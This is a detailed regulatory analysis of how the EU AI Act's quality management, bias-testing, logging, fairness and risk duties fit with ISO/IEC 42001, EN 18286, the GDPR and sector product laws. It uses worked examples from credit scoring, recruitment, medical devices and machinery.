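CEN-CENELEC's consultation draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes quality as compliance with all the EU AI Act's requirements for providers. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 instead works towards its own AI policy and objectives, which may include legal compliance alongside commercial aims.

The table below pairs the clauses of the October 2025 draft with the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 on the same subjects. The standard itself does not make these pairings, and the published version changed some of the draft's clause titles.

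| Draft EN 18286 | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Clause 4 | Identifying the legal requirements that apply, and a strategy for complying with them |
| 5. Management responsibility | Clause 5 | A quality policy aimed at compliance with the Act |
| 6. Planning | Clause 6 | A separate place for risks to the management system itself |
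| 7. Support | Clause 7 | Little; both cover resources, competence and communication |
| 8. Product realisation | Clause 8; Annex A controls on life cycle and data | Design, testing, data management and product documentation in the main clauses |
| 9. Operation and control | Annex A controls on operation, incidents and suppliers | Post-market monitoring, reporting of serious incidents, control of changes to a system |
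| 10. Performance evaluation | Clauses 9 and 10 | Little; both cover review and improvement |
| Annex on fundamental rights | Impact assessment in clause 6 | Guidance on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights |

The largest change is in clauses 8 and 9 of EN 18286, which fill 16 of the 29 pages between clause 4 and the annexes. ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same subjects in Annex A, where a company can exclude a control if it justifies the decision, but EN 18286 puts them in its main body. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 that excluded some data controls, perhaps because it bought its training data from a supplier, would have to reconsider that choice before claiming to follow EN 18286.

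The draft also separates two kinds of risk that a company can easily confuse. Clause 6.1 covers threats to the management system, such as losing the only employee who understands the test procedure. Clause 8.1 covers risks that arise in making the product, including harm to an applicant, which a company cannot offset by managing itself well.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a plan to tell a system's users about incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it and sooner in the most serious cases. A company could therefore have a plan for informing its customers but no procedure for contacting an authority.

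Parts of the draft, such as its clause on environmental sustainability, go beyond Article 17. But the committee also tried to limit the extra work, so a provider doesn't need a separate quality management system. The draft gives the example of a medical device manufacturer that adds the new requirements to the processes it already runs under ISO 13485, the quality standard for its industry.

EN 18286 is a standard for providers. A bank that buys the scoring tool is a deployer with its own duties under the Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 suits it better because the standard also covers organisations that only use AI.

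### The annexes that match the standard with others

The draft has a one-page annex on its correspondence with ISO 9001 and another on its correspondence with ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC label both annexes "informative", so they contain no requirements and a company can follow the standard without reading them.

The committee that wrote EN 18286 also made the crosswalks in its annexes, so they are probably more reliable than an outsider's table. They show where the two texts cover the same subject, but they do not make an ISO/IEC 42001 clause equivalent to the EN 18286 clause beside it or extend the presumption of conformity to ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the software company can use the second annex to find its existing procedures on competence, but it must then read clause 7.2 of EN 18286 to see whether they are sufficient.

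Annex ZA of EN 18286 sets out which requirements of Article 17 of the EU AI Act the standard aims to cover, and in which clauses. Consultants appointed by the Commission check this kind of annex before a standard is cited in the Official Journal. The annex is labelled informative, but it matters legally because a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. For example, EN 18286 mentions data management, but a provider that follows it has no presumption that its datasets meet Article 10.

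### Does the presumption reach Article 17 at all?

Article 40(1) of the Act grants a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives no presumption to a company that follows a quality management standard. The wording is also an awkward fit because the presumption applies to AI systems that conform to a standard, while a quality management standard applies to a company.

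The European Commission itself used the narrow wording in its updated request to CEN and CENELEC, where a recital ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15. However, one of the ten subjects in the request is quality management for providers, which those articles do not cover.

There are good arguments for a wider reading. Article 40(2), as amended in 2026, refers to both sections. Article 17(4) requires banks that rely on their governance rules to take the harmonised standards mentioned in Article 40 into account, which would make little sense if those standards could not deal with quality management. The Commission has also now cited EN 18286, and would have had little reason to do so if the citation had no effect. However, the Commission cannot extend the Act through an implementing decision, so the citation gives EN 18286 only as much effect as Article 40 allows. Smith, writing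 before the citation, was also cautious, saying that it would "hopefully" confer the presumption for Article 17.

The wider reading seems more likely to prevail, because the legislators, the Commission and the standards bodies have all acted as if it were correct. No court has tested it, because Article 17 does not yet apply. The choice between the readings has limited practical effect. Under the narrow reading, following EN 18286 would still be strong evidence of compliance with Article 17. Under the wider reading, the software company would still have to show that its scoring tool meets Articles 9 to 15, which no cited standard covers.

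### The rest of the series

The requirements for the AI system itself depend on standards that were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the drafts in July.

| Subject in the Act | Draft standards |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 |
| Data and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias |
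| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229, in several parts |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18281 on computer vision, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 |

By then, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more. Most of the published documents, including EN 18274 on the skills of professional AI ethicists, have no legal effect under the Act. The "EN" prefix doesn't show whether a standard gives a presumption of conformity, so a company needs to check the Official Journal.

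In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. They asked the committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work to complete six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group can write faster, but fewer people take part in the choices, and the Commission's original request had called for small companies and civil society to participate. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

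The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt them by the end of August 2027 for providers to have the presumption of conformity on 2 December, when the high-risk rules start to apply to uses such as credit scoring. This estimate is based on only one standard, and the Commission may need longer for those on bias or human oversight, where it has to assess technical requirements against rights. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can write its own common specifications.

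Even a complete series of standards would leave providers with much to decide. The Joint Research Centre thought it might be impossible to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and expected standards to define how a provider selects, measures and justifies a threshold. The standards would probably not set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for the software company. They would give it a procedure for choosing one and specify what evidence to keep.

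CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a report on how the standards fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, an abstract of that report, describes it as purely informative and without any presumption of conformity. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give the presumption either.

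### The work a certificate saves

The case for the certificate rests on the general management requirements in draft EN 18286. A certified company already controls its documents, keeps records of staff competence, assigns responsibility for AI, reviews its performance and corrects failures. Clauses 4, 5, 7 and 10 of the draft require much the same. If the company adopted the Annex A controls on life cycle, data and suppliers, it will also have test reports, data procedures and contracts that it can adapt for clauses 8 and 9.

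BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), a product page for the UK edition of EN 18286, recommends that companies with ISO/IEC 42001 use the mapping between their management system and the Act's obligations. It suggests that others extend an existing quality system or build their first one from EN 18286. BSI sells the standard and gives no figure for the work saved. The document counts by Butt and colleagues combine three instruments, so they do not show how many more documents a certified company would need to comply with the Act.

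How much work a company saves will depend on choices it made before certification. If its certificate covers only the customer service department, the team that builds the scoring tool will have to start from the beginning. If it defined acceptable risk in terms of lost revenue, it will have to redefine it in terms of the effects on people and repeat its risk assessments. A company that expects to sell high-risk systems in the EU can avoid much of this by having its certificate cover those products and keeping the standard's life cycle and data controls.

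However well the company prepared, it must still compile the technical documentation for each high-risk system, carry out the conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and, for most uses on the Act's list, register the system. It must also keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, whereas a certificate typically lasts three years.

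Following other international standards may reduce the compliance work on the AI systems themselves. The Joint Research Centre thought an ISO/IEC classification of transparency information could be a solid foundation for a European standard, and ISO and IEC have since published it as ISO/IEC 12792. The Centre also expected some security controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family to apply to AI. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, so a company that already follows these may find parts of them in the European standards.

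A company that only wants to comply with the Act has little reason to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first, since it can build its quality management system directly from EN 18286. The certificate makes more sense for a company whose customers ask for it or that also sells outside the EU. From December 2027, a bank choosing a newly released scoring tool should ask the supplier for the EU declaration of conformity, because a certificate cannot replace it.

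## Which requirements actually contradict each other?

Closing the gaps between an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the AI Act takes a company time and money, but the company can comply with both. Real contradictions between the instruments are less common, and people often use the word for differences that a company can work around.

### A test for conflict

Two requirements conflict when no single course of action satisfies both. To check for a conflict, a company tries to describe a course of action that meets both requirements. If it succeeds, there is no conflict, however expensive that course may be.

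Many apparent conflicts are differences in strictness. If one rule requires a company to keep a document for three years and another for ten, keeping it for ten meets both. Other apparent conflicts arise because two documents define the same term differently. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), which is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition. A company can record both kinds of risk in one register, with a column for each.

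Rules with competing aims are harder to judge, because one pushes a company to do more of something and another pushes it to do less. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a chart for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, finds "tension and inconsistency" between the AI Act and the GDPR, and attributes it to the different logics of product safety and fundamental rights. Such a tension becomes a conflict only when one law requires more than the other allows. Even then, one law may contain an exception that lets the other prevail.

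### Bias testing and sensitive data

The AI Act's duty to look for bias (Article 10) can conflict with the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data (Article 9). Leaving ethnicity out of the model does not avoid the problem, because other attributes can stand in for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of an agency that looks for student-grant fraud using type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. None of these reveals ethnicity, but the agency has to compare them with the students' ethnicity to find out whether any of them acts as a proxy.

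EU directives ban discrimination on six grounds, but the GDPR's special rules restrict data on only four of them: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that age and gender fall outside those rules, so a provider needs no special exception to compare refusal rates for men and women. For the other four grounds, explicit consent was usually the only exception available. A person who depends on the company's decision often cannot give consent freely, and in those cases the two requirements contradicted each other.

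Article 4a of the AI Act removes the contradiction by permitting the processing under six conditions. A provider must meet all of them.

| Condition in Article 4a | What the provider of a scoring tool would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try the test with other data first, or show why it cannot work |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Store ethnicity under codes, apart from names and loan files |
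| (c) Strict, documented access controls | Name the few employees with access and bind them to confidentiality |
| (d) No transmission to other parties, and no access by them | Keep the data from the banks that buy the tool |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) Written reasons in the records of processing | Explain why the data were strictly necessary |

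The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, though it does not oblige them to test for bias. The Commission had proposed relaxing the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The legislators kept the "strictly necessary" standard for everyone.

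The rest of the GDPR still applies, so a company also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data. A bank that only deploys the tool has no such obligation and would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests. It would then have to inform applicants and let them object, and if many did, the remaining sample might no longer be representative. Providers have a similar difficulty until Article 10 applies to them in December 2027, although the European Union made the permission available early so they could prepare.

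The two permissions also differ oddly in scope. The provider's is tied to the duties in Article 10, which concern training, validation and testing data, while the deployer's refers to harmful biases in general. On a plain reading, the bank may check its actual lending decisions for ethnic bias, but the company that built the tool may check only its development data. The provider must still monitor the tool after release, but it can ask the bank to run the check and send back totals for each group.

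### Outside audits and later proof

Condition (d) makes it harder to bring in an independent auditor, because the Act does not define "other parties". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a checklist developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, counts auditors among those who must not receive the data. Van Bekkum suggests that a trusted third party could sometimes be a useful extra safeguard, which assumes that someone outside the provider is allowed to handle the data in some form.

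If the Act's ban on giving other parties access to sensitive data is read strictly, it contradicts Annex VII. That annex entitles a notified body assessing a system to full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require. If those data still contain ethnicity labels, the provider cannot comply with both rules. A court would probably exempt bodies to which the Act gives access, and a provider can avoid the question by storing the labels separately.

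Private auditors have no such right. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) observes that they often receive a model's decisions but no data from the company, and proposes combining company data with public sources such as the census. Auditors can use the combined data to estimate a disparity or put limits on it, but cannot measure it directly. Alternatively, the auditor can write the test, let the provider run it and receive only the totals for each group. This complies with condition (d), but the auditor has to trust the provider's data.

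*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger method for recruitment. After applicants have received their results, an independent organisation asks whether they will share sensitive data for fairness monitoring. The organisation and the employer then use multi-party computation, a form of encryption that lets them calculate results for each group without either seeing the other's individual records. The researchers tested the method on a European job platform with more than ten million candidates. Article 4a's ban on access by other parties should not apply, because the method relies on consent under the GDPR instead. Its main weakness is that applicants who distrust the process may not take part, which can distort the sample.

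A provider can meet both its deletion and documentation duties, but it will have weaker evidence than the full data would give. Suppose an applicant sues two years after the provider corrected a bias and deleted the ethnicity labels. The provider cannot repeat the original test, but it can produce the test code, the measure it used, the number of people in each group and the results. The technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years, has to describe the data but need not contain the labels.

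*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes that auditors generate synthetic data from the real data, discard the real data and keep the synthetic set for future audits. Under Article 4a the provider would have to generate the synthetic set itself, because the auditor could not receive the real data. A good synthetic set would preserve the statistical patterns in the real data, but not the proof that the real data were accurate.

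If a test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so only the retention period limits how long the provider may keep the data. A long period would be hard to justify. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. The guidelines will cover bias detection and could be final by the end of 2026.

### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

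Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months. Article 5 of the GDPR forbids keeping data that identify people for longer than the purpose requires. These requirements appear to conflict because the first sets a minimum retention period and the second sets a maximum.

The GDPR's limit on how long personal data can be kept depends on the purpose, and complying with a legal duty is a valid purpose. The AI Act's duty to keep logs for at least six months therefore also justifies keeping them for that period. If this reasoning fails, the GDPR takes precedence, because the six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. If a national law required a bank to delete certain logs after three months, the bank would follow that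 law and still comply with the Act.

Suppose a loan applicant asks a bank to erase her data two months after it decides on her loan. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that a company is legally required to process, so the bank may keep the log entry until the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period ends. After that it needs another reason, such as a pending complaint or a longer retention period in financial law. The AI Act allows for a longer period by requiring banks to keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law.

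The content of the logs matters as much as the retention period. For a scoring tool, the Act requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, so an entry could contain the time, the model version, a code for the application and the score. The bank can keep payslips elsewhere and delete them on a different date. It should not copy the ethnicity labels from a bias test into the log, because Article 4a could require it to delete them before the six months end. Neither law requires a company to combine the two kinds of record, so a company that combined them would create the conflict itself.

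ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on event logs but sets no minimum retention period, so a bank that keeps its logs for six months can also satisfy that control.

### Measures of fairness

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. Fifty in A and 25 in B are qualified, and a tool selects exactly those 75 people. It makes no errors, so its error rates are equal for both groups, but its selection rates are 50 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B, a ratio of 0.5.

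US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The tool's ratio is far below 0.8 even though every decision is correct. The table shows what happens if the employer changes the numbers selected to reach 0.8.

| Selection | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people selected |
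|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| More people from B | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 15, all in B |
| Fewer people from A | 31 | 25 | 0.81 | 19, all in A | 0 |
| The same 75 places | 41 | 34 | 0.83 | 9, all in A | 9, all in B |

Each change makes the error rates unequal, for a reason that applies to any selection tool. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, T the share of qualified people the tool selects and F the share of unqualified people it selects. The group's selection rate is pT + (1 − p)F. If T and F are the same for groups A and B, their selection rates differ by (p_A − p_B)(T − F). This is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if T equals F, which means the tool does not distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

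The four-fifths benchmark allows only a small difference in selection rates. With equal error rates in this example, a ratio of 0.8 requires F, the share of unqualified people selected, to be at least three-sevenths of T, the share of qualified people selected. A tool that selected every qualified person would also have to select at least 43 per cent of the unqualified people in each group.

Two well-known theorems concern other measures. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a risk score generally cannot have the same meaning in both groups and also give equal average scores to their qualified members and to their unqualified members. The exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal shares of qualified people. Chouldechova's 2017 result concerns yes-or-no decisions and follows from an identity:

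F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × T

PPV is the share of selected people who are qualified. If PPV and the share of qualified people selected (T) are the same for both groups, but the share of people who are qualified (p) differs, then the share of unqualified people selected (F) must differ too. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 25 in B, and PPV and T are both 80 per cent. The tool selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from A, and 20 qualified and 5 unqualified people from B. It therefore wrongly selects 20 per cent of the unqualified people in A but only 6.7 per cent of those in B. Neither theorem applies to a perfect tool, but such a tool can still miss the four-fifths benchmark.

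Mathematically incompatible fairness measures would create a legal conflict only if binding rules required them, and the main rules do not. The 1978 guidelines use the selection ratio as evidence, and an employer can defend its procedure by showing that it is job-related. Employers cannot correct the ratio by setting different cut-off scores for each race, because federal law has prohibited that since 1991. New York City requires audits to report selection ratios but sets no pass mark. US federal and state authorities now disagree about how far bias rules should go.

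The AI Act does not specify a fairness metric. Article 10 refers to biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and *It's complicated* (2025) argues that addressing these biases takes more than technical measures. As He and colleagues explain, EU courts consider whether a practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and whether the company can justify it. A system's result on a fairness metric therefore does not determine whether it is unlawfully discriminatory. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF leave the choice of metric to the organisation.

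A company's own promises can still contradict each other. If its AI policy guarantees equal error rates and its contract with a customer guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8, no accurate tool could keep both for the applicants in the example. The company should choose one measure as the criterion, explain why, and report the others.

The choice may also depend on the data available. Calculating error rates requires knowing who was actually qualified, whereas calculating selection rates requires only the decisions and each person's group. If "qualified" means resembling people the company hired in the past, the difference between 50 and 25 may itself result from discrimination, and equal error rates would hide it.

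### How much risk may remain

Safety rules differ on when a company has reduced a risk enough. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Article 9 of the AI Act will require providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

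Manufacturers and regulators have already argued over such wording. Guidance in the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 described reducing risks until they were "as low as reasonably practicable", which allowed manufacturers to consider cost. The 2012 European edition kept the requirements but added annexes listing seven points where they fell short of the EU directives then in force. According to the annexes, manufacturers could not ignore negligible risks, cite economic reasons for not reducing a risk further, or count a warning in the instructions as reducing risk. Manufacturers objected that a duty to reduce every risk regardless of cost had no clear end point.

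The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 limited the duty to reduce risk by tying it to the balance of benefit and risk. ISO revised its risk management standard, ISO 14971, in 2019, and the Commission cited the European edition under the regulation in 2022. Manufacturers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but these must comply with the regulation.

Under the conflict test, the three rules differ mainly in strictness. A manufacturer can reduce each risk until any further measure would do more harm than good, and set criteria that do not accept cost as a reason to stop earlier. For example, the manufacturer of an AI tool that looks for tumours in scans could reduce false alarms by raising the tool's threshold, but the tool would then miss more tumours. Although the change is technically feasible, device law does not require it if it worsens the balance of benefit and risk, and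 Article 9 of the AI Act also calls for an appropriate balance between measures.

Article 9 is less clear about whether cost counts. The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, but the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Unlike the 2012 annexes, it also lists information and training for deployers among the measures. Punzi and colleagues turn the article into questions for providers, including how they define and measure acceptable residual risk and why they accept it for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A provider that answers these questions in writing will at least show an authority that cost was not its only reason for accepting the risk.

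ISO 14971 also leaves a gap for AI because it defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A manufacturer using it for a tool that works less well for one ethnic group would have to add discrimination to its analysis.

### Disclosure and confidentiality

The AI Act and the GDPR require companies to disclose information about their systems, while ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, leads them to restrict access to source code and confidential documents. A security manager might therefore think that giving an authority a scoring tool's design documents would endanger the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

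The conflict between keeping information confidential and disclosing it to authorities comes mostly from vocabulary. In the ISO/IEC 27000 family, confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, and an authority with a legal right to a document is authorised. ISO/IEC 27001 also has a control on identifying and meeting legal requirements. A company that sends the documents through a secure channel and records the transfer meets both the confidentiality and the disclosure requirements. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that the GDPR lets an authority demand any information it needs for its tasks. The AI Act adds to these powers for high-risk systems, and its Article 78 obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and source code.

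Disclosure to the people affected is more difficult, because they have no duty to keep trade secrets confidential. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected. The company does not have to publish its algorithm, but it cannot use secrecy as a reason to give no explanation at all.

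Contracts can cause more trouble than standards. Punzi and colleagues describe providers that build a recruitment system on another company's general-purpose model and cannot get the technical information they need to show compliance. The provider remains responsible for the finished system even if the supplier refuses to disclose that information. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The rules do not contradict each other, because a provider without such an agreement can still comply by choosing another model, though the change may be costly. A confidentiality agreement should allow any disclosure that the law requires.

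| Case | Type | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias testing with data on ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation | True conflict where people cannot give valid consent | Article 4a of the AI Act |
| Outside bias audits and later proof under Article 4a | Competing aims; possible conflict over notified bodies' access | Group totals, separate storage and kept test records; joint guidelines may clarify access |
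| Six months of logs and the GDPR's storage limit | Competing aims | The exception in Articles 19 and 26 for data protection law |
| Equal error rates and equal selection rates | Mathematical conflict between measures, not between the laws | A documented choice of measure; courts decide whether there is discrimination |
| Acceptable residual risk | Different strictness | Criteria that meet the strictest applicable law |
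| Disclosure duties and security controls | Different vocabulary, with competing aims over trade secrets | Authorised disclosure; an authority or court weighs trade secrets |

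## What happens when the AI Act and a product or sector law cover the same system?

When the AI Act and a product or sector law cover the same system, the more common problem is duplication, and the laws rarely contradict each other. For instance, a lift manufacturer already assesses safety risks under EU lift law. If the lift contains high-risk AI, the Act will also require the manufacturer to manage the AI's risks.

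Both laws normally apply. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) attributes this to a general rule that a manufacturer may sell a product only when it complies with every EU law that covers it. The Act contains several exceptions that reduce duplicated work, and the Digital Omnibus on AI added more in 2026. Which exceptions a manufacturer can use depends mainly on where Annex I of the Act lists the law that covers its product.

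### Section A and Section B

Annex I lists the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. Section A now contains eleven, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Manufacturers covered by these laws must also comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Section B contains the laws on cars, trains, ships' equipment, civil aviation and, since 2026, machinery. Under Article 2(2), almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products. The EU must instead work the Act's requirements into the rules for each sector.

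An AI system that detects pedestrians for a car and one that detects tumours for a hospital can both be high-risk, but the carmaker follows vehicle law, while the maker of the tumour detector follows both the AI Act and medical device law.

Manufacturers under Section A can combine the paperwork, but they must still meet every requirement. Article 8(2) lets them build the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures they already run under product law. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) do the same for risk management and quality management.

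### Limiting duties that product law already covers

The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties for high-risk AI in Section A products on two conditions. The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the limit must not lower the Act's overall protection.

Device law already requires manufacturers to give users clear information about a device's purpose, operation and limitations. If the Commission found this equivalent to the AI Act's rules on instructions (Article 13), it could release device manufacturers from all or part of that article. Manufacturers cannot make this judgement themselves. The duty applies in full until the Commission names both the product and the duty concerned.

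The Commission must do this by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. Either institution can then block an act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. An act adopted on the last day might not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to these products.

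Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which contain most of the duties of providers, importers and distributors. The Commission cannot use it to limit monitoring after sale, incident reporting or the duties of deployers, so a hospital that uses an AI device will keep its own obligations whatever the Commission decides for the manufacturer. The article also cannot help the supplier of a credit-scoring tool, because that tool is high-risk under the Act's list of uses, not through a product law.

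The hardest question is what counts as equivalent. The first condition refers to "health, safety or fundamental rights". On a loose reading, the Commission could drop the duty to examine training data for bias because device law protects patients' health just as well, even though it does much less about discrimination. The second condition makes that reading hard to defend, since dropping the duty would lower overall protection. The Commission will probably have to compare how well the laws protect each interest that a duty covers.

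### Moving machinery out of the Act

The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in 2026. For example, the manufacturer of a robot arm that uses AI to recognise a nearby worker and stop would have had to follow both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, but will now follow the Machinery Regulation alone.

In exchange, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity.

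*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the changes, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That is broadly right for manufacturers, but less so for companies that use the machines. The list of provisions that machinery law must reflect omits Article 26, on deployers. A factory with the robot arm will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for six months or tell workers about it before use. Workplace safety law still applies, but it was not written with these duties in mind. The list also omits Article 25, on written agreements with AI suppliers.

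Delay would also have different effects under the two approaches. If the Commission is late with the delegated acts under Article 2(13), manufacturers of medical devices and toys will have to follow both laws in full. If it is late with the machinery rules, only the general safety requirements for machines will cover the robot arm, because the AI Act's requirements will not apply to it and machinery law will not yet contain them. The legislators set the 2028 date to avoid such a gap, but the Commission could still miss it.

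Civil aviation was already in Section B, and the 2026 changes to it are smaller. Seven articles of the aviation regulation now require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. This is weaker than the instruction for machinery. The Commission can take a requirement into account and still depart from it for good reason, and it has no deadline for adopting any rules.

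### When compliance with another law is enough

The Act sometimes treats compliance with another law as compliance with one of its own duties. Article 42(3) does this for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products. For example, a software company might sell a scoring tool that banks install on their own computers. The tool counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the tool and the company's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act, and the declaration of conformity under that law shows the level of protection that the AI Act requires. The company must still show that the tool is accurate and robust.

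The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the EU repeated it in the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find. As MDCG points out, the rule does not cover medical devices, which fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Their manufacturers have to show compliance with the AI Act's Article 15 through the device assessment.

Article 26(5) contains a similar rule for banks. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and tell the provider about problems. A financial institution meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so a bank using the scoring tool does not need a second monitoring procedure. A lender not covered by those rules would need a monitoring procedure for the same tool.

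The exception mentions only monitoring. The same paragraph also requires a deployer to suspend a system that it has reason to think is dangerous and to inform the authorities, and a bank should not assume that the exception covers these duties. The bank must still assign human oversight, check that the input data it controls are relevant, and tell applicants that it uses the system.

### The comparison with banking law

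The European Banking Authority, which develops common rules for the EU's banking supervisors, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The law firm Hogan Lovells cautions in *AI regulation in financial services* that this does not mean the two frameworks fit together seamlessly.

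The caution is justified because two laws can be consistent and still protect different people. Under EU capital rules, a bank that calculates its capital with its own models must use representative data and avoid material biases. Bias here means a systematic error in the model's estimates, which could leave the bank with too little capital. It does not necessarily mean that the model treats one group of applicants worse than another.

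Suppose a model scores 1,000 borrowers, of whom 100 belong to an ethnic minority, and 5 per cent of each group will default. The model predicts default rates of 14 per cent for the minority and 4 per cent for everyone else.

| Group | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 100 | 14 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 36 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The total is exactly right, so the bank would hold enough capital for these loans. But it would overestimate the minority's risk almost threefold and could wrongly refuse many minority applicants. A supervisor concerned only with the bank's solvency might not notice this error, but Article 10 of the AI Act will require the provider to look for it. A bank therefore cannot assume that a model that has passed a capital review would also pass a bias test.

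Hogan Lovells also notes uncertainty over which models the Act covers. Banks have long used simple statistical formulas for scoring, and these may count as AI when a bank combines them with automated inference or decision-making. The firm says banks therefore make cautious assumptions about the Act's scope, so some may do work the law does not require.

### Joint standards

Article 40(2) now requires the Commission to ask the European standards organisations for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. The European Union wants these documents to build on harmonised standards already cited under each law, and expects them to reduce repeated testing, documentation and reporting. A lift manufacturer could then follow one document for both its lift and the AI inside it.

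This is likely to take years. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but neither it nor the standards bodies have a deadline. The standards for the AI system itself were still drafts in October 2026, so there was little on the AI side to combine. Some of the new documents may also be guidance that gives no presumption of conformity, because the article calls for harmonised standards only "as appropriate".

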